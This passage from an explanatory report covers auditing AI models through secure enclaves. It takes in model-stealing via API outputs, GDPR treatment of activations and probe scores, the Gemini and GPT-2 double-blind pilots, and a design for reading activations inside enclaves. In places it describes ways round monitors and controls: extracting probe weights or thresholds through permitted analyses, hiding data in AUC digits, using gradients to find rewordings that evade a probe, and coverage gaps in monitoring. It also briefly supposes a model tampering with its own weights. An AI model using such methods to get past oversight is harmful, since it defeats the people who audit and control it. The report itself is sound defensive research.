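Developers often keep a model's size and structure secret so that competitors can't copy them, but some of this information leaks through ordinary outputs. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered the width (the number of entries in h) of several OpenAI models through the company's API.

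The attack exploits the model's last step, which multiplies h by a large matrix to give every possible next token a score. If h has 2,048 entries, each set of 50,000 or so scores is a combination of the same 2,048 patterns. Someone who collects enough sets can work out how many patterns there are, and therefore how many entries h has, much as a chemist could analyse a thousand paints and find that they were all mixed from three pigments.

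Carlini and colleagues found that the models ada and babbage had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. For under $20, they also recovered the matrix used in the last step, apart from some mathematical ambiguity. They determined the width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo too, and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000. These models are old, and one matrix is far from enough to make a working copy, but the attack shows that outsiders can discover parts of a model's design without seeing any activations.

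An outsider with access to activations can find the model's width by counting the entries in a vector. An auditor who receives activations from every layer also learns the number of layers. Even a copy of a linear probe reveals the width, because the probe has one weight per entry.

Activations can also show where a model came from. Fine-tuned models tend to produce activations similar to those of the model they started from. Dong and colleagues used this similarity to identify, almost perfectly, whether a model derived from Llama-2, Llama-3 or Qwen2.5. The same method could reveal that a company had presented a modified open-weight model as its own work.

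Activations can also reveal secrets about what the developer taught the model or told it to do. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on models that Cywiński and colleagues (2025) had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle identified the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. The descriptions of Claude's suspicions about Russian speakers led Anthropic to faulty training data, which had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. Many products also begin each session with confidential instructions, which an attacker could recover from activations in the same way as a user's prompt.

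The number of layers is only mildly sensitive, and a developer could reasonably share it with an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. Imitation is a more serious concern, because a rival can learn much more about how a model works from thousands of numbers per token than from the one token it outputs. Dong and colleagues trained Llama-3 to reproduce the activations of two closely related models, and in most of their tests this helped them recover prompts. The evidence is limited, since copying an unrelated frontier model would be much harder, but it supports the usual compromise of giving outsiders scores and keeping the activations with the developer.

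### Whether activations are personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It doesn't mention activations or probe scores, so applying that definition to them requires some inference.

Under the GDPR, information relating to a person is personal data if someone could identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. The court applied this to a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them.

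Activations stored under a user's account number are very probably personal data for the company that holds the account, because they encode what the user wrote and the company knows or can find out who the user is. The regulation does not state this directly. The activations may also be personal data about other people, such as a patient whose symptoms a doctor typed in.

Nikolaou and colleagues similarly argue that anyone who stores or transmits these activations is in effect handling the user's text and should have the same legal duties as anyone else who handles it. If they are right, a provider that promised zero data retention but kept the activations would not really have deleted the prompts. They are computer scientists proposing how the law should treat their discovery, so their view carries less weight than a regulator's.

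European regulators have mainly considered whether a trained model contains personal data from its training set. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a language model's weights don't contain any. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took a stricter view in Opinion 28/2024. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, directly or through queries, is insignificant. Legal scholars Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards had argued in 2018 that some models could count as personal data because attacks can recover training data from them.

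The Board's opinion doesn't address the activations that a user's prompt produces. But if a regulator applied the same test to them, activations from which an attacker could recover 80% or more of the prompt's tokens would surely fail.

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the names replaced by codes isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't reasonably identify anyone. A developer might therefore argue that activations sent without names or account numbers are anonymous in an auditor's hands. The argument is weak if the auditor can use the activations to recover a prompt that contains a name, an address or a detailed medical history. It is much stronger if the auditor receives only totals, such as the number of alerts per day.

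### Scores that label a user as suspicious

A score reveals little of what a user wrote, but it can still be personal data. A record that account 4821 scored 0.91 for cyberattacks contains an assessment of that user. Under the reasoning in *Nowak*, the assessment's purpose and effect link it to the person even if nobody can recover a word of the prompt. Deleting the text and keeping the score therefore reduces what a thief could learn, but the GDPR may still apply to the record. A score linked only to a company, with no way to identify the employee, would probably not be personal data.

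Calculating such a score is probably also "profiling", which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, including their behaviour or reliability. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Closing a casual user's account might not have such effects. An automatic report to the police probably would, and a ban that stopped a freelancer from working might.

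The company that calculates a score could be responsible for the resulting decision even if another company acts on the score. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency was making an automated decision when lenders relied heavily on its score. By analogy, Article 22 could cover a developer that sent scores to a host if the host banned every account above a threshold. Human review before the ban would greatly reduce this risk, but only if the reviewer read the conversation instead of approving every alert.

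The regulation also requires personal data to be accurate. In the earlier example of a service with a million sessions a day, about 5,000 of the 5,090 flagged sessions were harmless. Recording all the flagged users as attackers would be wrong for 98% of them. A better record would give the probe's score and version, and whether anyone had checked the alert. It is less clear whether Article 10, which restricts the use of data on criminal offences, covers a suspicion that someone sought help with a crime.

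A flagged user can ask for a copy of their personal data, which would ordinarily include the score. If an automated decision followed, they can also ask how the company reached it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that such an explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, and that providing a complex formula isn't enough. A company that considers the details a trade secret must disclose them to a regulator or court, which then decides what the person may see. A developer could therefore probably keep a probe's weights from a suspected attacker, but would struggle to justify giving no explanation.

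Legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that European law gives people much less control over what others infer from their data than over the data they supply. Disproving a probe's score of 0.91 is much harder than correcting a misspelt name, especially if the company has deleted the conversation that was scored.

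## Google's double-blind test of a Gemini model

An evaluator who tests a closed model through its developer's API reveals the test questions to the developer. If the developer instead gives the evaluator the model's weights, it may lose control of them. A double-blind test avoids both problems by putting the model and the questions on a machine whose contents neither side can read. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested one of Google's Gemini models this way.

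The evaluators studied the model's answers to fixed sets of prompts. They did not read activations, test a monitor or watch live traffic. But a developer could run a probe on the same kind of machine, and the pilot gives some idea of how much two organisations would still need to trust each other.

Test questions need to be kept from a model's developer, who may train on them, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the pilot's technical report, cites a study of 31 models that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of about half. An auditor's labelled attacks would need to be kept from the developer for the same reason.

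### How a secure enclave works

Whoever runs a computer can normally read everything in its memory. They can also run a different program from the one a customer asked for and send back invented results. A secure enclave makes both much harder.

The protection starts with secret numbers that Intel or AMD burns into each processor that has this feature. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key, with which it signs statements, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each chip's public key so that others can tell a genuine chip from software that imitates one.

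The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a different key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. A technician who removed the memory modules would find only scrambled data. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk.

Encryption keeps the operator out, but a program inside the enclave could still send data to the operator. Both parties therefore need to know exactly what software is running, including the firmware that starts the machine, the operating system, the program that launches applications, and the application itself. These layers form the trusted computing base, and a flaw in any of them could undo the protection. The operating system has to be modified to remove remote login, because an administrator who logged in could change the code after everyone had checked it.

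Each layer measures the next one before starting it. To measure a layer is to compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character of the software changes. A common method combines the fingerprints into one running value:

mₖ = H(mₖ₋₁, H(layer k))

H is the hash function and mₖ is the value after layer k. If someone alters the operating system, the value changes at that layer and every later one. Finding a different program that restores the expected value is practically impossible.

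The chip then signs a statement, called the attestation, that contains the measurements and a public encryption key the enclave created when it started. Only this enclave can read data encrypted with that key. If the attestation didn't include the key, a dishonest operator could forward a valid attestation from one machine and collect the data on another.

A measurement is only useful to someone who knows which software it belongs to. Reproducible builds let anyone check this, because the publisher releases source code that produces the same file, bit for bit, on any computer. An auditor can read the code, build it, hash the result and compare it with the attestation, or rely on someone else's rebuild if they don't have time. If the publisher had substituted different software, one honest person could expose this by rebuilding the released code and publishing the mismatch.

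Each party checks the enclave's attestation for itself before sending any data. It gives the enclave a random number that the attestation must include, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as new. It also checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares every measurement with the value it expects. It sends its data only if they all match.

These steps protect one customer from the company that runs the machine. Two customers can also use an enclave to keep secrets from each other, if they agree on the program first. In the standard example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They start an enclave with a short public program that accepts two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Each millionaire checks the attestation and then sends their balance. In a double-blind test, the secrets are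 a model and a set of prompts.

### The 2026 pilot

Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest Gemini 2.5 model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it first, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. The Singapore institute wrote its own private prompts to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

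The enclave was a virtual machine in Google's cloud. An Intel processor encrypted its main memory, and the model ran on one Nvidia H100, a graphics processor with its own protected mode. PySyft, an open-source library from the non-profit OpenMined, coordinated the work. Its procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares the prompts and the code for the test.
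2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it.
3. Each asks the enclave for an attestation and checks it.
4. If necessary, each uploads a mock model or benchmark, so that the other can write code that fits the real one.
5. Each uploads its real code and data.
6. Each reviews and approves the other's code.
7. The enclave runs the code once both have approved it, and sends the result to whichever party they chose in advance.

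The evaluators couldn't see Gemini's weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers. AVERI's staff themselves decrypted and judged the answers to the MLCommons prompts, whereas MLCommons normally uses a group of models for grading. Trask and colleagues don't report how many prompts the evaluators used or how Gemini scored, so the pilot is evidence about the method but not about the model's safety.

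The sixth step is difficult when the code is also secret. The code that runs Gemini would reveal a lot about the model's design, but AVERI had to be sure that the code wouldn't copy the prompts to Google. A tool called syft-restrict lets a party black out parts of its code if those parts call only functions from an agreed list. The list might allow a function that adds two matrices, but not one that opens a network connection. A reviewer can't tell what the hidden parts compute, but knows that they can't send anything out.

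The compromise didn't fully work for Gemini. Its code depends on proprietary Google functions, and replacing them with open-source equivalents would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code or restrict it to the list, and knowingly accepted this. The program that served the model exchanged data with the rest of the enclave through a channel between programs on the same machine. It didn't need a network connection, but that is a weaker safeguard than being unable to open one. AVERI was partly relying on Google's good faith, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

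The party that starts the enclave can also switch it off, but gets no other powers over it. Google could presumably have stopped the machine even if another party had started the enclave, because Google runs the cloud. An enclave protects secrets and results but can't prevent a shutdown. This was a small problem in the pilot, since the evaluators would have noticed an interrupted test and could have asked for another. It would be a bigger problem for a monitor on live traffic, where a few hours without monitoring could be enough for an attack.

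### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

Anthropic and AISI, the UK institute, had tried an earlier version of the method in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial as a small-scale experiment. Anthropic used GPT-2 in place of its own models, and AISI used five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public collection of biology questions, in place of confidential questions.

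| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, already public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, proprietary |
| Test data | Five rows of a public dataset | Unreleased prompts from MLCommons and Singapore's institute |
| Cloud company | Microsoft | Google, which also owned the model |
| Hardware | AMD processor and Nvidia H100 | Intel processor and Nvidia H100 |
| Code that ran the model | Visible to the evaluator | Partly hidden |

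The 2026 pilot was the more serious test because both sides had something to lose. But the 2024 arrangement was better in one respect, because Microsoft ran the machine and owned neither the model nor the questions.

Writing and approving the evaluation in 2024 took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Computation took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so people accounted for 96% of the time. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives a looser figure of "under two hours" for running the evaluation. The participants found the technical detail hard to follow and wanted something as simple as the lock icon that browsers show for a secure website.

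Half an hour is quick, but this was a trivial evaluation of a public model. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck in the Gemini pilot. An activation monitor would need another review each time the developer refitted the probe, though later reviews could be shorter if they covered only changed code.

Beers and Toner also point out that OpenMined's procedure has always let the model's owner refuse a question. They suggest that legislation could require owners to accept important research. The European Commission already has such a power, and an enclave would let it keep its test questions secret without trusting a company to turn off its logs.

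### What enclaves cost

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of the H100 enclave at less than 5%, a figure from Nvidia, which sells the processor. They don't report a measurement from the pilot.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, measured much higher costs with an enclave that had no graphics processor. They also designed a way to connect an audit to the model that the public later uses. It has up to three stages:

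- In an optional first stage, an enclave compresses the model and signs a statement linking the hashes of the original and compressed versions.
- The auditor and the developer then load the encrypted test and model into a new enclave. It runs the test, releases a single overall result and signs a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. The statement goes into a public log.
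- Users later reach the model through another enclave, which compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that it came from the audited model.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They compared it with the same model outside an enclave:

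| | Enclave | No enclave, same number of cores | No enclave, same hourly price | Graphics processor, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

On the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues summarise its cost as 2.2 times that of ordinary processors and 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but the second figure compares ordinary processors without an enclave to the graphics processor.

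A 500,000-token test would cost $29 and take just over three days in the enclave, compared with 60 cents and 41 minutes on the graphics processor. An auditor could afford the $29 and might tolerate the wait, but no company could serve the public at the enclave's speed of 1.84 tokens per second. The enclave had so little memory that the researchers had to compress the model to 4 bits per weight, which probably explains some of the lost accuracy.

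They expect enclaves with graphics processors to cut the overhead to perhaps 5 times, which is still far above Nvidia's 5%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since a complete auditing system does more than run a model, but neither is a measurement of a large model in daily use.

### What the two sides still have to trust

Enclaves require trust in the chip maker. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer helps the cloud company cheat, the attestation is worthless. The lowest layers of software in the processor are closed-source, so nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild them. Customers have some protection because everyone with the same hardware gets the same low-level software, so an operator can't give one victim a special version. Researchers have also broken into enclaves through weaknesses in the hardware.

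The parties could rely less on any one manufacturer by repeating the test on chips from several manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues note that this makes the result harder to fake but the model and the questions easier to steal, because a flaw in any one of the chips could expose both.

Google's multiple roles in the pilot are a more avoidable weakness. An enclave is meant to protect its users from the cloud company, but in AVERI's case that company was also the developer that stood to benefit from seeing the prompts. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI depended on Google for evidence about Google's own machine. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust that others must place in Google. An evaluator could reduce the trust required by checking the chip maker's signature directly or by renting the machine from another cloud company. Google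 might not want to put Gemini's weights on a competitor's machines, although Anthropic already lets AWS run Claude.

AVERI also couldn't reproduce the enclave's operating system. Google publishes the source code and the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the process that produces the measurements from the code. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody without the keys can produce an identical file. An evaluator can confirm that the machine runs the version Google published, but has to rely on Google and the outside validators for assurance that this version was built from the published code.

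The pilot's model was small enough to fit on one processor. An H100's 80 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 40 billion parameters at two bytes each. A trillion-parameter model would need at least 25 H100s, and the connections between them would need encryption too. The timing of messages between processors could also leak information about the model. These problems may not hold companies back for long. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI began testing a service in November that runs its most powerful models on attested hardware for a small group of customers.

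Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help contain very capable models. If a model tampered with its own weights or the software around it, the measurements would no longer match and the machine would stop. The enclave would have to keep measuring itself while it ran, because ordinary attestation measures software only when it is loaded.

### Which monitoring claims an enclave could support

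The method is best suited to testing a developer's claim about how well its monitor detects harmful sessions. The developer could load its model, probe and threshold into an enclave, and the auditor could add secret labelled sessions. The enclave would then need to return only how many harmful sessions and how many harmless ones the probe flagged.

Suppose the auditor brought 1,000 harmful sessions and the roughly 33,000 harmless ones needed to verify a false-positive rate of 0.009%. If the probe flagged 900 of the harmful sessions and none of the harmless ones, it would pass the false-positive check, and its estimated recall would be about 90%. The developer wouldn't have seen the sessions, so the auditor could reuse them after the next model update. The harmless sessions could come from a bank or hospital that wouldn't let the developer read them.

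Google's pilot didn't include the code for such a test, which would have to read activations inside the enclave. Tinfoil (2026), a company that provides enclaves, describes working with Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, on tests with grey-box access.

Like any audit of a separate copy, including Google's pilot, this test would not show whether customers get the same model and probe. The third stage of *Attestable Audits* could address this by running the public service in enclaves too and having each one check that it has loaded the audited model. Each enclave could check the probe in the same way.

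Some companies already run live services in enclaves. Microsoft publishes a policy for one of its Azure services that specifies the approved model, the software that runs it and the instructions it receives, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). A similar policy could also specify a probe. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how public attestation logs would let an auditor check later what ran on a given day.

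An attestation could also support the claim that a monitor checks for nothing else, since an extra probe would change the measurements. But this works only if outsiders can inspect all the software. In the pilot, AVERI couldn't inspect part of Google's code. That part could have contained a probe for any subject, and the attestation would still have been valid.

Enclaves do much less to support a claim about coverage. A company might run 1,000 servers with a probe and 50 without one, and valid attestations from the 1,000 would reveal nothing about the other 50. Customers could protect their own sessions by using software that connects only to servers with the right attestation. Attestation also can't show that anyone acts on alerts. An enclave could sign a count of the alerts it sent, but an auditor would still have to ask the company's staff how they responded.

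## Reading activations inside an enclave

Google's pilot let outside evaluators query a model without being able to copy it. The Brussels think tank Pour Demain has designed a system that would also let them study the model's activations. Alejandro Tlaie Boria, who did the research as an adviser there, moved in September 2026 to OpenMined, the non-profit whose software coordinated Google's pilot.

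Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, favoured "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators analyse a model's internals but never hold its weights. At the time, they considered it unknown whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, turns the idea into a design for finding problems that black-box tests can't reliably detect, such as abilities a model suppresses or hazardous knowledge its developer failed to remove. The model and the evaluator's tests run in an enclave. The tests reach the model's internals through an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, a standard set of functions that return measurements without revealing the weights. An egress control limits what the evaluator can take out of the enclave.

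### What the interface allows

In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) list four kinds of analysis. They wrote it for Tinfoil, which has an interest in making the method look practical because it sells enclave services and supplied the platform for Pour Demain's trial.

The simplest analysis is to record the activation h for each token at a chosen layer. An evaluator could then fit a probe to these activations and compare it with the developer's.

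Steering changes the activations while the model works. The evaluator's code adds a multiple of some vector v:

h′ = h + αv

For instance, an evaluator could set v to the average difference between a model's activations when it suspects a test and when it doesn't, then use a negative α to weaken that suspicion. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this kind of access to deal with suspicions that a model doesn't write down.

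Some models contain many separate blocks, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. Routing analysis shows which experts were run. If questions about nerve agents went to an expert that rarely handled ordinary chemistry questions, the evaluator would know where to look for knowledge that the developer claimed to have removed.

Input gradients measure how much a score would change if the numbers representing an input token changed slightly. For token j, with vector xⱼ and gradient gⱼ,

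change in score ≈ gⱼ · (change in xⱼ)

An evaluator looking for rewordings that get past a probe could start with the tokens that have the largest gradients, instead of trying words at random.

Withholding the weights does not fully protect the developer, because detailed measurements can reveal them. A linear probe's score is w·h + b, so its gradient with respect to h is w. An interface that returned that gradient would reveal all of the probe's weights in one request. Gradients with respect to the input are safer, because the layers between the input and h mix w with the model's own weights.

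Raw activations can also expose a developer's secrets. Some steps in a language model just multiply a vector x by a matrix W to produce another vector, y. If x has 5,120 entries, someone who obtained x and y for 5,120 suitable tokens, about ten pages of text, could solve for all of W. Most layers are more complicated, but someone could still use their activations to imitate them. Protecting the developer's secrets therefore depends mainly on what is allowed to leave the enclave.

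### Egress control

According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, Pour Demain's egress controls restrict and monitor the data that evaluators export. A rule allowing only short, rounded results would be very effective against bulk theft. If evaluators could export only AUCs rounded to three decimal places, each AUC would have 1,001 possible values and carry about 10 bits. A thousand of them would carry about 1.2 kilobytes. By comparison, one token's activations at one layer can take up 10 kilobytes, and the weights of a 744-billion-parameter model take up 744 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter.

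But 1.2 kilobytes is more than enough to hold a small secret, such as an alert threshold or the number of layers. A dishonest evaluator could write code that returned the threshold disguised as the digits of an AUC. Limiting the size of the results won't prevent this, so the developer also needs some assurance about the code that produces them.

A developer can also use egress control to suppress findings. If it reviewed each result before approving its release, it could block an embarrassing one or learn something about the secret test questions. The two sides could avoid this by agreeing in advance on the form of the results, which the enclave would then release automatically.

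Limiting outputs to fixed forms suits tests of a known probe but not exploratory research. An evaluator who noticed a probe failing on a strange group of prompts would want to examine the activations for those prompts one by one, which a strict output rule forbids. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges some tradeoffs between scrutiny, security and efficiency. In this design, the tradeoff is largely that looser output rules might let an evaluator discover more but also steal more.

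### Where to put the enclave

The ICML paper describes three ways of deploying the system, which place trust in different parties so that more developers will take part. Who has to trust whom depends largely on who runs the machine. A developer would feel safest keeping the machine in its own data centre, but the evaluator would then have to rely on the company it is examining, as AVERI did in Google's pilot. If the evaluator ran the machine, the developer would have to send its weights to an organisation with far less experience of protecting them. A cloud company has that experience, but it may compete with the developer.

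A public computing centre would be more neutral, but it would need expensive processors and protection against foreign spies. *A Blueprint for a Secure EU AI Audit Ecosystem* recommends connecting audits to Europe's public supercomputers and its planned AI "gigafactories". It proposes starting with voluntary pilots and making audits mandatory once the pilots have shown that the method works.

### The trial on GLM-5.1

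Pour Demain tested part of the design on GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, running in an enclave with eight Nvidia H200 graphics processors. It read the activations with vLLM-Lens, an open-source tool from the UK institute AISI that works with the vLLM serving program. Pour Demain also demonstrated the access and egress controls. The trial largely settled the doubt about size that Tlaie and Farrell had raised a year earlier.

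McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by 33% to 38% when vLLM-Lens was attached, compared with 5% to 7% in ordinary use. The difference comes from how the central processor sends commands to the graphics processor, which does the arithmetic. Producing one token takes hundreds of these commands. vLLM normally records the sequence once, and the central processor then replays it with a single command for each later token, a shortcut called CUDA Graphs.

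vLLM-Lens can't use this shortcut. It attaches small pieces of Python code, called hooks, that copy out the activations as each layer runs. A replay repeats only the graphics processor's own operations, so the Python code would never run. vLLM-Lens therefore turns the shortcut off, and the central processor has to send every command separately.

In an enclave, each command has to cross an encrypted link. The data can't go directly from one memory to the other, so the system encrypts it, copies it to a shared staging area and decrypts it on the other side. In another Tinfoil post, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) measured the delay on the B300, a newer processor than the H200. Issuing one command took 7.4 microseconds outside an enclave and 26 inside. At those rates, a thousand separate commands would take about 19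 milliseconds longer in an enclave, while a single replay command would take 0.02 milliseconds longer. Commands slowed by a factor of about 3.5 on the B300 and about 2 on the H200's generation.

McCann-Sayles and Verma tested this explanation by turning the shortcut off without attaching vLLM-Lens:

| Set-up | Time outside an enclave | Time inside | Added by the enclave | The same figure for GLM-5.1 |
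|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vLLM, with the shortcut | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary vLLM, without the shortcut | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| vLLM-Lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Losing the shortcut explains nearly all of the extra overhead, and the hooks add a few percentage points at most. The times seem to come from another model, which McCann-Sayles and Verma don't name. If so, GLM-5.1's overhead was 33.4%, and the 38% figure is for the other model.

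The percentages understate the full slowdown because they compare vLLM-Lens in an enclave with vLLM-Lens outside one, where it is already slow. Ordinary serving took 0.445 seconds, while vLLM-Lens in an enclave took 2.168 seconds, 4.9 times as long. Most of that slowdown came from turning the shortcut off and attaching the tool, not from encryption. Those two changes multiplied the time by 3.5, and the enclave then multiplied it by another 1.4.

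An auditor could easily tolerate this slowdown. Running 371 conversations past three lie-detection probes on GLM-5, a closely related model, took less than six minutes on 20 processors without an enclave, and taking a third longer would add about two minutes. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest, as future work, reducing the slowdown by having the tool turn the shortcut off only for the layers it reads. For a probe that reads one layer out of 80, nearly all the commands could stay in the recording.

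OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the announcement of an event it held with Pour Demain in November, puts the overhead of running the model in an enclave at 5% to 7% but gives no figure for reading its activations there.

The trial also tested only part of the interface. vLLM-Lens reads and steers the vectors that pass from layer to layer, but its published functions don't include routing analysis or input gradients. Gradients should take considerably more computation, because they require working backwards through the model after each run.

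### How ready the hardware is

The ICML paper calls the hardware "production-ready" but acknowledges that the instrumentation layer still has to be built and tested. The trial supports the first claim on speed and size. Security is harder to establish, because a trial without attacks can't show how well the machine resists them.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, is more cautious. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) describes enclaves as a useful extra layer of defence that still has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications. It says they aren't enough on their own to secure a whole system, and advises organisations to adopt them only where the benefits exceed the development costs. Companies can reasonably use enclaves to protect hospital records from a curious administrator, but a developer worried about a foreign intelligence service would want more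 evidence that they are secure.

A model too large for one graphics processor has to send partial results between several. Verma and Drean report that the H200 doesn't encrypt those connections and instead isolates the eight processors in a machine as a group. Someone with physical access to the machine might be able to intercept activations as they pass between processors. The B300's generation encrypts the connections, but its enclaves slow models down more.

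### Whether a developer would accept it

GLM-5.1 is a poor test of whether a developer would agree, because anyone can already download its weights. The best evidence that one might is Google's decision to put Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave. Anthropic has also published a white paper on running a model on confidential hardware, so at least two leading developers take the technology seriously.

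Reading activations would require Google to reveal more than it did in the pilot, such as the model's width and number of layers. The interface could hide some of this by accepting descriptions such as "the middle layer" and by building steering vectors itself from examples the evaluator provides. Trask and colleagues say the next milestone for double-blind tests includes both enclaves that span many machines and software that hides a model's architecture.

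A developer with its own serving software would also have to write an interface for capturing activations. vLLM-Lens works with models served through vLLM, whereas Gemini depends on Google's own functions. Outsiders would need to check that the "capture activations" function really returned the model's activations, because a dishonest developer could return those of a better-behaved model. An evaluator could make this harder by steering the activations and checking that the answers changed as expected, but couldn't easily rule it out.

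The ICML paper attributes developers' refusal mainly to the risk of exposing trade secrets. Even if the design removed that risk, developers would have other reasons to refuse. The test would take their engineers' time, might delay a release and could produce an embarrassing finding. A developer that volunteered might offer an older or smaller model, as Google did.

The EU's powers could change this calculation, because a developer that had to give the European Commission access might well prefer an enclave with strict egress rules to handing over the weights. Two specialists from the EU's AI Office agreed to join the discussion at the Brussels event, where Tlaie Boria was due to propose a European pilot. Their agreement shows interest but doesn't commit the Commission to anything.

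A more demanding pilot would use a closed model and include a team hired to misuse the interface. The team would get the same access as an evaluator and try to extract the weights, the threshold or the system's confidential instructions through permitted analyses. Developers would learn much more about the risk from how much the team recovered than from another measurement of speed.

### From an auditor's prompts to live traffic

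An auditor chooses the test prompts and can consent to any use of them, but live prompts belong to users who aren't party to the agreement between the auditor and the developer. Activations can reveal most of a prompt's text, so an export that would be harmless in an audit could expose a private conversation. The egress rule would have to protect users as well as the developer, and users would need some way to check that it did.

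A live service would also need a smaller interface, one that only reads activations and runs only probes that the parties have approved. Steering is useful in an audit because nobody relies on the altered answers, but on a live service it would let an outsider change what the model tells a customer.

That restriction would make it faster. An auditor needs flexible hooks because they don't know in advance what they will want to examine. A monitor does the same small calculation for every token, so engineers could include it in the recorded sequence and keep the shortcut. The 33% figure is therefore a poor estimate of a live probe's overhead.

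Moving the monitor's score off the graphics processor could still cause delays. Verma and Drean found that in an enclave, even a tiny transfer to the central processor can hold up the next token, because the serving program stops until the transfer finishes. Some programs avoid this by handing the transfer to a separate worker. A monitor that only alerts staff could keep its highest score on the graphics processor and send it once, at the end of the session. A monitor that has to stop an answer midway, like OpenAI's, would need to send scores as the model writes.

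The enclave would probably add more overhead than the probe, though published estimates vary widely. In Verma and Drean's tests of Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s, the wait between tokens more than doubled when the machine handled a single short request. With 32 long requests at once, the wait rose by 49% and the machine kept 70% of its normal output. NVIDIA also says that small units of work slow down most, because the overhead of sending encrypted commands is spread over less computation. Another enclave vendor, Phala, reports losses of 13% to 25% on the B300. Verma and Drean measured overheads as low as 1% with serving software adapted to enclaves.

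A developer that kept 70% of its output would need about 430 extra servers to do the work of 1,000. At a 1% overhead, it would need about 10. Needing 430 more would rule out enclaves for most services, while 10 more would be a minor expense. Whether a developer can afford live monitoring in enclaves therefore depends heavily on how much engineering it has put into its serving software.

Some traffic may run on hardware that can't support this design. elsiejang1 reported in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that, as of October 2025, Google's own AI chips (TPUs) did not offer enclave protection, and that leading developers were spreading their models over several clouds and kinds of chip. An auditor can choose a suitable machine for a test, but a monitor has to run on the machines that serve users. If a developer served 40% of its sessions on chips without enclaves, a monitor that depended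 on enclaves could cover at most the other 60%.

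## Monitoring private traffic for an agreed purpose only

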